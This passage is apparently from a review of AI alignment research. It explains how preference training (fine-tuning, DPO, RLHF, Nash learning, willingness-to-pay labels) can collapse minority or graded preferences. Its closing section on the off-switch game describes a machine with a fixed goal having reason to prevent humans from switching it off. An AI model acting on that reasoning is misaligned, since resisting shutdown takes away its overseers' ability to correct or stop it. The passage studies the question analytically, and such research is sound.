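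The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers, at opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each dimension, which gives 12 runs per set-up. They then tested the models on 1,536 questions they had held back, including all the questions about work and family.

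The researchers trained three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4) with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. They also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama-3.1 with RLHF.

For Llama-3.1 with supervised fine-tuning, the averages over the 12 runs were:

| Multiple-choice measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% |
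| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% |
| Recognises which answer fits which side | 76% | 11% |

Default collapse is expected from this training, since every target answer is on the same side. The loss of steerability is surprising. When the researchers told the trained models to answer from the other side, they still chose the trained side on almost every question. The results were nearly the same for work and family, topics that were not in the training data.

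The loss was smaller when the models answered in their own words. Another language model rated how well these answers followed an instruction to take the untrained side, on a scale where 1 meant arguing for the opposite side, 4 meant neutral and 7 meant following the instruction completely. The average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the answers still favoured the requested side overall. A model that no longer picks the requested option from a list may still be able to argue for it.

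#### Smaller penalties and divided labels

Dierking and colleagues' β is the inverse of the one used here, so their RLHF settings of 5 to 1,000 correspond to 0.2 to 0.001. When all the labels favoured one side, RLHF models chose that side by default on 52% of questions with β = 0.2, 69% with β = 0.05 and 90% with β = 0.02. Steerability in the multiple-choice test fell during training at every setting, and it fell faster when β was smaller.

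DPO showed the same pattern more clearly. It produced near-complete default collapse at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80% with β = 2 and fell below 25% with β = 0.05.

The researchers repeated the RLHF runs after reversing the labels on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. These are the shares of questions on which the models chose the majority side by default:

| Labels favouring the majority side | β = 0.2 | β = 0.001 |
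|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | 47% | 70% |

With the weakest penalty, a 75 to 25 split in the labels had the same effect as unanimity, because the reward model learned that one side was better without learning that a quarter of the labels disagreed. It scored the majority side higher on nearly all the questions, including most of those where the label had been reversed.

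A 55 to 45 split did less damage because the reward differences were tiny, with medians of 0.01 or less. A perfect Bradley–Terry fit would give a difference of 0.20. The rewards in this experiment are therefore on a much smaller scale than in the calculations above, so a β of 0.1 is a much stronger penalty here. A difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by only 1.05 with β = 0.2, but by about 22,000 with β = 0.001.

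Some of these figures are uncertain. The researchers scored multiple-choice answers by comparing the probabilities of the two answer letters, but some trained models gave both letters little probability (13% in total with β = 0.1). Each set-up was also trained only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. In free text, the loss of steerability followed the length of training rather than β, and the models with the weakest penalty ended up easier to steer than those with β = 0.1.

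#### A repair

A model might not follow an instruction because it fails to recognize which answer fits the requested side, or because it recognizes that answer but does not choose it. Dierking and colleagues found mostly the first kind of failure, since recognition usually also failed on the questions where steering failed.

The collapsed Llama-3.1 models then received further training only on questions about which answer expresses a given side. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the models still chose the trained side by default on 90% of questions. A developer could therefore keep a deliberate default and restore the model's ability to depart from it.

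This does not prove that losing recognition caused the loss of steerability. The researchers note that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one may carry over to the other. The two also do not always change in the same direction. In a second experiment, with survey questions on politics, supervised fine-tuning raised recognition from 13% to 33% but lowered steerability from 46% to 31%. The repair raised both to about 65% in that experiment.

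### Choosing the mix of perspectives directly

Soft Preference Learning takes its proportions from the labels, but developers may want different ones. A chatbot's answers need not be 75% individualist just because 75% of the annotators are individualists. Dierking and colleagues therefore propose **stance-distribution matching**, where the developer sets how often each perspective should appear. Training then subtracts a second penalty, weighted here by λ, for deviating from this target.

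In theory, the second penalty changes only how often each perspective appears. Within a perspective, the relative probabilities of the responses are the same as under ordinary training. If P(s) is the probability that ordinary training gives perspective s, and q(s) is its target, the new probability is proportional to

P(s)^(1 − w) × q(s)^w, where w = λ/(β + λ)

Suppose there are two perspectives with one response each, people prefer the first by 80 to 20, and both the reference and the target are 50 to 50. With β = 0.1, ordinary training gives the first perspective 99.9999% of the probability. Adding the second penalty reduces this to 78% with λ = 1 and 53% with λ = 10. If β then approaches zero while λ stays at 1, the first perspective rises only to 80%, so weakening the KL penalty no longer eliminates the second perspective.

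The practical version is less exact. A language model rates the stance of each response, and training compares the target with the ratings pooled over all relevant prompts. A policy could meet an even target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. Someone who repeatedly asked the same question would never see the other perspective. Dierking and colleagues argue that a pooled target is more natural, because the proportions that matter in deployment are those across all prompts that touch on the dimension. But a pooled target does not preserve the degree of preference on any particular question.

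Two preliminary runs tested the method by rewarding one side of one cultural dimension and setting a target for another dimension. The models moved to the rewarded side of the first dimension and closer to the target on the second. The experiments do not show whether the method preserves steerability.

### Training on pairwise preferences

All these methods except supervised fine-tuning reduce comparisons to one score per response. **Nash learning from human feedback**, introduced by Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind, avoids this step. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method uses a neural network to estimate the probability that people prefer one response to another. Two language models then play a game in which each tries to produce the response that people would prefer.

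The aim is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. An equilibrium policy has at least an even chance of winning against any other policy. If there is no KL penalty and the two entries for each pair add up to 1, the equilibrium policy is a maximal lottery.

In example A, the Nash equilibrium policy always produces a, the action that a majority prefers to every other, while a reward-based policy with a very small β always produces b. In example B, the equilibrium policy mixes all three actions, while the reward-based policy nearly eliminates x.

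With two responses and no penalty, the equilibrium policy always produces the majority's choice, even if the split is 51 to 49. Adding a KL penalty makes the policy's probabilities depend on the size of the majority. If each player maximises its chance of winning minus β times its KL divergence from a uniform reference policy, the log-odds of x over y are (p − 1/2)/β, where p is the share of people who prefer x. With β = 0.1, the policy produces x 62% of the time when p is 0.55 and 95% of the time when p is 0.8. Bradley–Terry log-odds grow without limit as p approaches 1, but p − 1/2 cannot exceed 1/2, so the policy still sometimes produces y even when everyone prefers x.

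The method takes more work to use. Slocum and colleagues say that, like similar algorithms by Swamy and colleagues and by Chakraborty and colleagues, it can give proportional representation under some conditions but requires complex training with several interacting models.

#### When the equilibrium policy mixes

Liu and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty or ties between responses, the equilibrium policy mixes several responses exactly when there is no pairwise winner, meaning a response that beats each of the others. If there is a pairwise winner, a player that always produces it wins more often than not against any other policy. Otherwise, every response loses to some other, so an opponent could exploit a player that always produced the same one. An equilibrium policy that mixes must use at least three responses.

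The paper also proves that a reward model can score the majority's choice higher in every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. The model does not have to reproduce the shares. Example A has no cycle, so suitable rewards exist, but the standard fit does not find them.

How often a policy would mix in practice depends on how often there is a pairwise winner. Liu and colleagues study a model in which a fixed number of annotators rank the responses partly at random, and no response has an overwhelming advantage. As the number of possible responses grows, the probability of a pairwise winner approaches zero. With three annotators, it shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses, so a winner is about a tenth as likely with 10,000 responses as with 100. This is because, for any given response, there is nearly always one among the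 many alternatives that two of the three annotators prefer.

They conclude that Nash learning is more likely than reward-based training to preserve minority preferences. This conclusion depends heavily on how random the rankings are. In the collections of real elections described earlier, one candidate beat every other head-to-head in over 99% of political elections and about three-quarters of small online polls. Elections have far fewer options than a language model has possible responses, but annotators may also agree more often than the paper's model assumes. For instance, they may agree that a correct answer beats all the incorrect ones.

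The result also depends on how the game is scored. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) considers games in which a player's payoff is a function Ψ of the share that prefers its response. For the equilibrium policy to choose a pairwise winner whenever there is one, Ψ(t) must be at least Ψ(1/2) for every share t above 1/2 and less than Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2. For the policy also to mix whenever there is no pairwise winner, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) must be at least 2Ψ(1/2) for every t.

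The plain share satisfies both conditions. Its logarithm satisfies only the first, because a heavy defeat lowers the score more than an equally heavy win raises it. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next by 90 to 10, and a fourth loses to all three by 55 to 45. With the plain share as the score, the equilibrium policy produces each of the three a third of the time and never produces the fourth. The policy always produces the fourth if the score is the logarithm, because that response never loses heavily.

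## When the size of a preference matters

If a degree of preference measures how much better one action is than another, a label that records only which response someone preferred leaves that information out. An agent choosing between two responses to one prompt doesn't need it, because the agent can take the better one. The degree matters when a gain in one place means a loss in another, and training a language model involves many such trade-offs.

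### Trading one prompt against another

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that no training method can reliably make these trades from comparisons alone. Their argument has three steps:

1. Training cannot improve every response at once. Among the models a developer can reach, some do better on one prompt and worse on another.
2. A comparison shows which of two responses to a prompt is better, but not how much better.
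3. Choosing between such models requires knowing how large the gains and losses are, so a method that has only comparisons will sometimes choose the wrong model.

The first step was to track the loss on 100 validation examples while training a model with DPO. The overall loss fell, but for 27% of the prompts the loss was higher at the end of training than at the start.

Their main example compares two models on three prompts:

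| Improvement | Better model | Size of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids a critical medical error | A | 100 |
| Small improvement | B | 0.2 |
| Small improvement | B | 0.2 |

Model B wins two comparisons out of three, but model A is better overall, because 100 is far more than 0.2 + 0.2.

The proof of the general result needs only two prompts. Suppose model A is better on the first and model B on the second. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and prefers A, while the other cares more about the second and prefers B. Both would label every comparison the same way, so a training method would return the same model to both, and that model would be wrong for one of them. Collecting more comparisons would not help, since the developers would agree on those too.

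The result rules out a method that always finds the most preferred model. It does not show how often existing methods fail. Comparisons are enough if one model is at least as good as the others on every prompt.

### What choice frequencies can add

The proof assumes that each label records a preference exactly, but real labels vary. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the size of a preference can be estimated from how often the labels favour each answer. If 99% of labels favour the medical correction, its reward is 4.6 higher than that of the erroneous answer. An improvement 500 times smaller would raise the reward by about 0.009 and win only 50.2% of the labels. Adding up the differences gives model A a total of 4.6 and model B about 0.02, so the comparisons are enough to identify the better model after all.

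But labellers can also agree almost unanimously on a small improvement. Whitfill and Slocum imagine two pairs of responses. In one pair, the responses are identical except for an obvious spelling error in one of them. In the other, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. Almost everyone would choose the better response in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important. If 99% of labels favoured each of the three improvements in the table, model B would win by 9.2 to 4.6.

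A choice can be easy without being important, as when two physiotherapy clinics differ only by £1 in price. Data on how often people choose each option is often missing anyway, since a pair typically gets only one label.

### Asking people what they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five hired labellers for their **willingness to pay**, the most they would be happy to spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. The labellers made over 25,000 judgements on pairs of responses from two existing collections. They reported that naming an amount made each judgement take about 6–10% longer.

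One labeller gave a value of 6.34 to a proper answer about data structures when the alternative was only an error code. In another pair, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" accurately, and the better one was worth only 0.13 more.

A reward model can learn from these amounts by minimising the squared error between the stated payment and the difference in the two responses' rewards. Whitfill and Slocum prove that if the payments are accurate for every prompt and pair of responses, maximising the resulting average reward finds the most preferred model available. They also use a version of DPO that trains the policy directly on the payments.

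On held-out pairs, this version predicted the payments with 55.92% lower squared error than ordinary DPO. The payments therefore contain information that the comparison-based fit missed. But some advantage was to be expected, because this version was trained to predict payments and ordinary DPO was not. The test also cannot show whether a payment measures how important an improvement is.

#### Results of training on payments

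The most direct experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so it was practical to ask labellers which model they preferred overall. In 90.3% of 401 cases, the payment-based method favoured a model the labeller liked at least as much as the other, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where the payment-based method was right in 44 and DPO in 16. Both counted as right when the labeller was indifferent. However, the labellers had already put a price on each improvement, so they may have chosen models partly to be consistent with those prices.

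A second experiment replaced people with an existing reward model, which supplied either the exact difference in reward between two responses or only which one scored higher. Training on the exact differences gave a 50% higher average reward than DPO, and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO after more than 14,000. The size of a preference can therefore be very useful when it is accurate, but human estimates of it may not be.

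The third experiment trained a language model, Mistral-7B, on the human payments:

| Measure | DPO | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Favours the preferred response when the difference is in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
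| Favours the preferred response when the difference is in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The results fit the argument, since the model trained on payments did not get noticeably more pairs right but did better on the important ones and worse on matters of style. The evidence is fairly weak, though. Both methods scored close to the 50% expected from guessing between two responses, and Whitfill and Slocum give no error margins for these figures. The results also depended heavily on the KL penalty. With β = 0.01, the payment-trained model favoured the preferred response 65% of the time and DPO 50%, but with β = 0.25 both fell to 34%.

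### Whether payments measure importance

The labellers did not pay anything. Whitfill and Slocum cite a meta-analysis to argue that hypothetical and real payments do not differ greatly, but people have more experience of valuing ordinary goods than of valuing a better chatbot response. Some labellers valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money, and the dataset includes both kinds of answer.

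Five labellers are too few to represent a chatbot's users. They agreed with each other about 67% of the time on a small set of pairs used to check consistency. Only one labeller judged each pair in the training data, so the data can't be used to correct an unusual judgement about a particular pair.

The method also assumes that utility is linear in money, so that an improvement worth $5 is five times as good as one worth $1. This is reasonable for small amounts but less so for large ones. Suppose a labeller has $100 to spend and her utility is the logarithm of the money she has left. She would pay up to about $9.50 for an improvement that adds 0.1 to her utility, but only about $63 for one that adds 1.0. The second improvement is ten times as important to her, but she would pay less than seven times as much for it, so the method would understate the importance of the most serious corrections.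 Chambers and colleagues similarly note that when the payment someone would accept to switch options is in money, conclusions drawn from it can depend on the curvature of the utility function.

Payments from different people are also hard to combine. Whitfill and Slocum avoid this problem in their theorem by treating the preference as the developer's own. In practice they combine five people's payments and divide each person's by their standard deviation, which keeps a labeller who names large sums from counting for more. But it also gives someone who depends on a chatbot for medical advice the same overall spread of values as someone who uses it to write limericks. Rescaling each person's payments separately doesn't change how that person would trade one improvement against another, but it does change how much each person counts.

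### Recovering strength from other signals

Developers may not need to ask for payments if they can recover some information about preference strength from data they already have. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues point out in *ResponseRank* (2025) that standard reward models already learn some of this information. To predict choice probabilities accurately, a model needs reward differences of the right size. A neural network can learn these from many related pairs, because it tends to give similar responses similar rewards.

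One study correlated the true sizes of utility differences with the sizes that a reward model predicted. In synthetic data, where the true utilities were known, the correlation for the Bradley–Terry model was well above zero. This suggests that ordinary reward models can learn something about the strength of preferences.

Kaufmann and colleagues accept that this information can be weak and noisy and that it depends on the model's assumptions. The data also give little basis for comparing utilities across subjects, and none if annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code.

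#### Ranking the comparisons themselves

ResponseRank adds a signal that may indicate how strong a preference is, such as how quickly an annotator answered. Fast answers often go with strong preferences, but some people answer faster than others. The method therefore groups comparisons for which the signal should mean the same thing, such as those from the same annotator, and uses only how the signal ranks them within each group.

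It then ranks the comparisons in a group from strongest to weakest. Each comparison's score is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the other, and the method adds an artificial item with a score of 0 at the bottom of the ranking. The model learns rewards that make the whole ranking probable. To do this, it has to give the preferred response the higher reward in every comparison, which keeps the scores above 0, and give stronger preferences larger scores.

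For example, suppose an annotator took one second over the first comparison and three seconds over the second. If the reward differences are 2 and 1, the probability of the correct ranking is

e²/(e² + e + 1) × e/(e + 1) = 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49

If the differences are 1 and 2 instead, the probability is only 0.22. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is the same in both cases because it sums one term per comparison, regardless of which comparison has the larger difference. When a group has only one comparison, ResponseRank reduces to Bradley–Terry.

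On synthetic data, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model using 61–83% as much data. Results on MultiPref, the collection with four annotators per pair, depended on the signal:

- With agreement between annotators as the signal, the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose by 3.0 percentage points.
- With the annotators' own labels of "slight" and "clear" preference, it rose by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.
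- Response times did not help, possibly because annotators also had to give reasons and other ratings, which affected how long they took.

The most successful signal, agreement, is the share of annotators who agree, which is not really a measure of how strong their preference is. Annotators would presumably agree about an obvious spelling error as readily as about a dangerous medical error, and they might spot the spelling error faster. RewardBench 2 mainly tests whether a model picks the better response, so the gain shows that agreement helps a model rank responses, but not that the model has learned which improvements matter most.

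#### Learning what "slightly better" means

Some datasets record whether annotators judged a response slightly or significantly better. Developers have usually turned these labels into numbers by hand. Meta's Llama 2 team, for instance, tried requiring reward margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 between responses for four levels of preference. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that such numbers are arbitrary and not based on any model of how people assign labels.

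Their method learns the boundaries between levels together with the rewards. If d is the reward difference between two responses, and "slightly better" covers the range from t₁ to t₂, then

P(slightly better) = σ(t₂ − d) − σ(t₁ − d)

A larger d makes the higher levels more likely. If the model already orders the training examples correctly, multiplying all the rewards and boundaries by the same number greater than 1 always improves the fit, so the boundaries need a penalty on their size.

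Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on each of two datasets with seven preference levels, from −3 to +3, and evaluated the six combinations on two benchmarks. The version that uses the same boundaries for "better" and "worse" had the highest overall score in seven of the 12 tests, and methods with hand-set numbers were best in four of the others.

The improvement in predicting strength was clearer. On 448 test pairs, the method predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. When the researchers fitted boundaries to reward models already trained with hand-set numbers, the best results were 16.1% for the exact level and 48.7% for within one level.

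On RewardBench, the method also made 35% fewer errors than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model (282 instead of 433). Its average error margin, the amount by which it scored the wrong response higher, was 87% smaller (0.50 instead of 3.83). Smaller margins are useful because policy training amplifies reward differences. Some of the reduction may come from a difference in scale, though, since dividing all of a model's rewards by seven would shrink its error margins by 86% without improving any prediction.

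Moving every training label by one level hardly changed the benchmark scores. This is reassuring if annotators use the scale inconsistently, but it also suggests that these benchmarks are a poor test of whether a model has learned the right preference strengths. An annotator may also label both a corrected spelling and a corrected dose "significantly better", and learning the boundaries between levels will not separate the two.

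### How much average utility comparisons can lose

Even if comparisons cannot identify the best action, they may lead to one that is nearly as good. **Distortion** measures the worst case. It is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method actually chose, in the situation where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the utility they could have had. (The "metric distortion" mentioned earlier is similar, but uses distances between voters and candidates.)

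In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate distortion for several training methods. They assume that users have different utilities, each between 0 and 1, and that each user chooses x over y with probability σ(k(u(x) − u(y))). Users choose almost at random when k is small, and nearly always choose what is better for them when k is large. The analysis covers one prompt at a time, so the trade-off is between users, not between prompts.

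#### A minority that cares a lot

Suppose k is 4.6, so a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99% of the time. About 18.7% of users value response *a* at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining 81.3% value *a* at 0 and every other response at 0.1.

When users compare *a* with another response, the minority nearly always chooses *a*. The majority chooses the other response only about 61% of the time, because its preference is weak. Across all users, *a* wins 0.187 × 0.99 + 0.813 × 0.39, or about 50% of the time. The other responses also tie with one another, since no user prefers one to another.

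Every comparison is therefore an even split, and a method that gets one comparison from each user cannot identify *a*. If there are many responses, it will probably choose another one. The average utility is 0.187 for *a* and 0.081 for any other response, so choosing *a* would have given users 2.3 times as much utility on average.

By making the majority's preference even weaker and adjusting the size of the groups, Gölz and colleagues show that no method can guarantee a distortion below

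(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k))

when each user provides one comparison. Several comparisons from the same user could help, because a method might notice that the users who choose *a* do so consistently. But the same limit still applies to any method that gives a response that loses to all the others no more than an equal share of the probability.

#### Bounds for the main training methods

Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion possible. The proof uses the fact that its policy has at least an even chance of beating any other allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. The win rate between two policies can exceed one half by at most

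k × (U/4 − cV), where c = (σ(k) − 1/2)/k

Here U and V are the average utilities of the first and second policies. If the first is the Nash policy, this expression cannot be negative, so V/U is at most 1/(4c), the same value as the lower limit above.

Without a KL limit, RLHF chooses by the Borda rule, as does DPO in this analysis. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most the square of the Nash figure:

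| k | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | RLHF and DPO, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large k, the true worst-case distortion for RLHF is at least about k, twice the figure for Nash learning. Distortion grows with k because choices become less random, and that randomness contains information about the strength of preferences. If the majority in the example always chose the option it slightly preferred, nobody could tell its weak preference from the minority's strong one.

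Limiting how far the policy can move from the reference does not affect the guarantee for Nash learning, but it can make RLHF much worse. In one example, k = 10 and there are three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*. One user in 5,000 values *b* at 1 and the others at 0. Everyone else values *c* at 1, *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0. Annotators nearly always compare *a* or *b* with *c* rather than with each other. Response *b* beats *c* in about 2.5 comparisons out of 10,000, and *a* beats *c* in about 2.2, so the reward model scores *b* slightly higher than *a*.

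Now suppose the reference policy almost never produces *c*, and the KL limit prevents training from making it much more common. The policy can still move freely between *a* and *b*, and it moves to *b*, which has the higher reward. Users get an average utility of about 0.0002, when *a* would have given them 0.1, or 500 times as much. The distortion of RLHF can therefore grow exponentially with k. If the method for choosing pairs draws the two responses together instead of independently, the distortion has no upper limit.

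This example depends on annotators comparing responses that the policy rarely produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy. All the bounds assume that people's utilities can be compared on one scale and that everyone's choices follow their utilities equally closely. The spelling example violates the last assumption, since people may notice an unimportant difference more reliably than an important one.

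#### Reducing the loss

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes these results as a limited-information problem, in which a method can reach approximately high welfare even though comparisons cannot identify the best response exactly. Using information about who is asking can improve the approximation. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a single policy that gives different answers to members of different, possibly overlapping groups. With enough data, the policy achieves Nash learning's bound within every group at once.

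The loss can be much smaller if members of a group want similar things. When almost all of them share a favourite response and the policy is free to choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and used other ratings to measure utility. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among a chatbot's possible answers, but the test measures utility directly instead of inferring it from choices.

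Another way is to ask for a little information about strength. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) cites earlier work showing that even a few bits of information about utility can reduce distortion in elections. The paper proposes asking whether a preference is strong or weak, because people find it hard to put exact numbers on their utilities. In the example with 18.7% of users, one such question would separate the groups, because nearly everyone with a strong preference would be choosing *a*.

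## Whether acting on a collapsed preference is safe

There is a simple argument that collapse does no harm. An agent can take only one action, so it could never act on every degree of preference. The action with the most support is the best one available, and if it turns out to be a mistake, someone can go back to the degrees and choose again.

The argument works well for the listener with two recordings, but less well for a policy that answers a million people. The listener can play only one recording tonight, she leans towards the Berg, and if she is disappointed she still remembers what she liked about the Juilliard.

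An agent takes one action at a time, but that action need not be one of the two it was comparing. A doctor who is 60% sure that surgery is better can order a scan. A chatbot can ask what the user meant, or cover both interpretations in one answer. A policy also acts many times, so it can give different users different answers even though each user gets only one.

The action with the most support is also not always the best, as the choice between surgery and physiotherapy showed. Suppose an action does 1 point of good with probability 0.6 and 2 points of harm with probability 0.4. Its average value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so doing nothing is better. A reward model trained on comparisons may not reveal this, because comparisons can leave out how large the benefits and harms are.

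### Whether anyone can still use the degrees

An analyst who still has the table of graded preferences can reopen a decision, which is one reason Orlovski wanted decision-makers to see more than the top option. This is harder with a deployed language model because users see only the response, though its developers may have kept the comparisons, the reward model and the reference policy. Even the developers may learn little about disagreement from the rewards, since Zhang and colleagues found that reward models were about as decisive when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

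A user can also correct a policy by asking it for the other view. Dierking and colleagues argue that a narrow default is acceptable only as a starting point that users can override, but they found that one-sided training can destroy a model's ability to follow such requests. They add that this ability is not enough, because users seldom say which principle they want a model to apply, and the model has to infer it from the conversation.

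Developers who collect new comparisons to recover the degrees of preference will learn little if annotators compare pairs of a collapsed policy's own responses, because the two responses will rarely differ. In example A, training with β = 0.1 produced a policy that gives response b 98.8% of the time and response a 1.2% of the time, so only about 2.4% of pairs drawn from it would contain both. If the preference between two responses were 80 to 20, the same training would leave about two such pairs in a million.

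### Choosing in proportion to the degrees

A policy could avoid collapse by choosing each action as often as people prefer it. Suppose 55% of users want short answers and 45% want long ones, and the chatbot cannot tell which kind of user it is talking to. If it always gives short answers, it satisfies 55% of users. If it gives short answers 55% of the time, it satisfies

0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 50.5%

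Matching the split does worse than always serving the majority, as it did for the clinic that divided its patients between two treatments. If the majority's share is p, matching lowers the share of users satisfied by (1 − p)(2p − 1). This loss is largest when p is 0.75. At that value, always serving the majority satisfies 75% of users and matching satisfies 62.5%.

Fairness is one reason to accept this loss. Under matching, a user who wants long answers gets them 45% of the time instead of never, but a user who wants short answers gets them 55% of the time instead of always.

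Matching also does better than always giving short answers if dissatisfied users can try again. Within three attempts, matching would satisfy 87.5% of users, while always giving short answers would still satisfy only 55%. A fixed order works better than chance, though, because a chatbot that gives a short answer first and a long one second satisfies everyone by the second attempt.

To satisfy more than 55% of users on the first attempt, the chatbot has to learn something about each user. If it guesses from the conversation which kind of answer a user wants, and is right 70% of the time for both groups, following its guesses satisfies 70% of users. If it is right less than 55% of the time, it should ignore its guesses and give everyone short answers. A user who states her preference once, for example in a settings menu, can get the right kind of answer every time.

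### Taste and danger

Proportional choice is much worse when one of the actions is dangerous. Suppose 99% of annotators reject an answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, and 1% prefer it because they miss the error. A policy that matches these shares would give the dangerous answer about 10,000 times in a million uses. Ordinary training with β = 0.1 would practically eliminate that answer.

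However, collapse can also make a policy less safe. If 55% of annotators miss the error, the same training makes the policy recommend the dangerous dose 88% of the time, compared with 55% under matching. Both rates are unacceptable, so a developer could instead let a minority block an answer. Zhang and colleagues mention a strict version of this rule, under which a chatbot refuses if any users think it should. Such a rule catches errors that most people miss, but it lets the most cautious users decide for everyone.

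Two requests that divided annotators in MultiPref show why one rule will not suit every disagreement. One user wanted a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Another asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one response listed some while the other said that physical discipline is not acceptable. In both cases, the four annotators might split evenly between the two responses. But a user who gets the wrong poem loses little and can ask for another, whereas a wrong answer about the pet could lead someone to hurt an animal.

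### When asking is worth the cost

Suppose the agent with the risky action can ask someone who knows whether the action is good. The agent then acts only if it is, and gains 1 point. This is worth 0.6 points on average, or 0.5 if asking uses up 0.1 points. Asking is therefore better than acting at once (−0.2) or doing nothing (0).

The best choice depends on how likely the action is to be good:

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Do nothing | Ask first |
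|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1.85 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.60 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.89 |

If p is the probability that the action is good, asking is better than doing nothing when

p × gain > cost of asking

and better than acting at once when

(1 − p) × harm > cost of asking

In this example, the agent should ask when p is between 0.1 and 0.95. If the possible harm were 200 points instead of 2, the upper limit would rise to 0.9995.

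This is a strong argument against discarding the degrees too early. An agent that knew only that the action was more likely to be good than bad could not distinguish a probability of 0.60 from one of 0.99, so it would not know whether to ask. Even when the degree doesn't help the agent choose between two actions, the agent may need it to decide whether to choose yet.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same kind of calculation to study whether a machine would let a person switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, because it cannot achieve the goal while it is off. The paper proposes giving the machine the goal of doing what is best for the person, while leaving it uncertain about what that is.

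In the game, a robot is considering an action that has utility U for a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it continue or switches it off. The payoffs, which the robot and the human share, are:

| Robot's choice | Human would switch it off | Human would let it continue |
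|---|---|---|
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human lets the robot continue only if U is at least zero. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two choices, is then the smaller of two numbers:

- the probability that the action is good, times its average benefit if it is good;
- the probability that the action is bad, times its average harm if it is bad.

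In the worked example these are 0.6 and 0.8, so waiting is worth 0.6 before subtracting any penalty for asking. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. If the human presses the switch, the robot learns that the action was bad. A shutdown caused by lightning would reveal nothing about U, so the robot would have no reason to allow it.

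How much the robot gains from waiting depends on how uncertain it is about U. Suppose its estimate of U is a normal distribution with mean 0.2. If the standard deviation is 1, waiting is worth 0.31 more than acting at once. If the standard deviation is 0.1, waiting is worth less than 0.001 more. The expected benefit of acting is the same in both cases, but in the second the robot has almost no reason to wait, and even a tiny penalty for asking would remove it.

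Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve the problem, because a robot that is completely uncertain about what the human wants cannot choose a sensible action to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

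#### People who make mistakes

The human in the game may also choose badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler travelling alone to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car is fairly certain about what it should do, and the toddler is unlikely to recognise a real problem.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) extend the calculation to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. They show that the robot needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good and if it is bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case.

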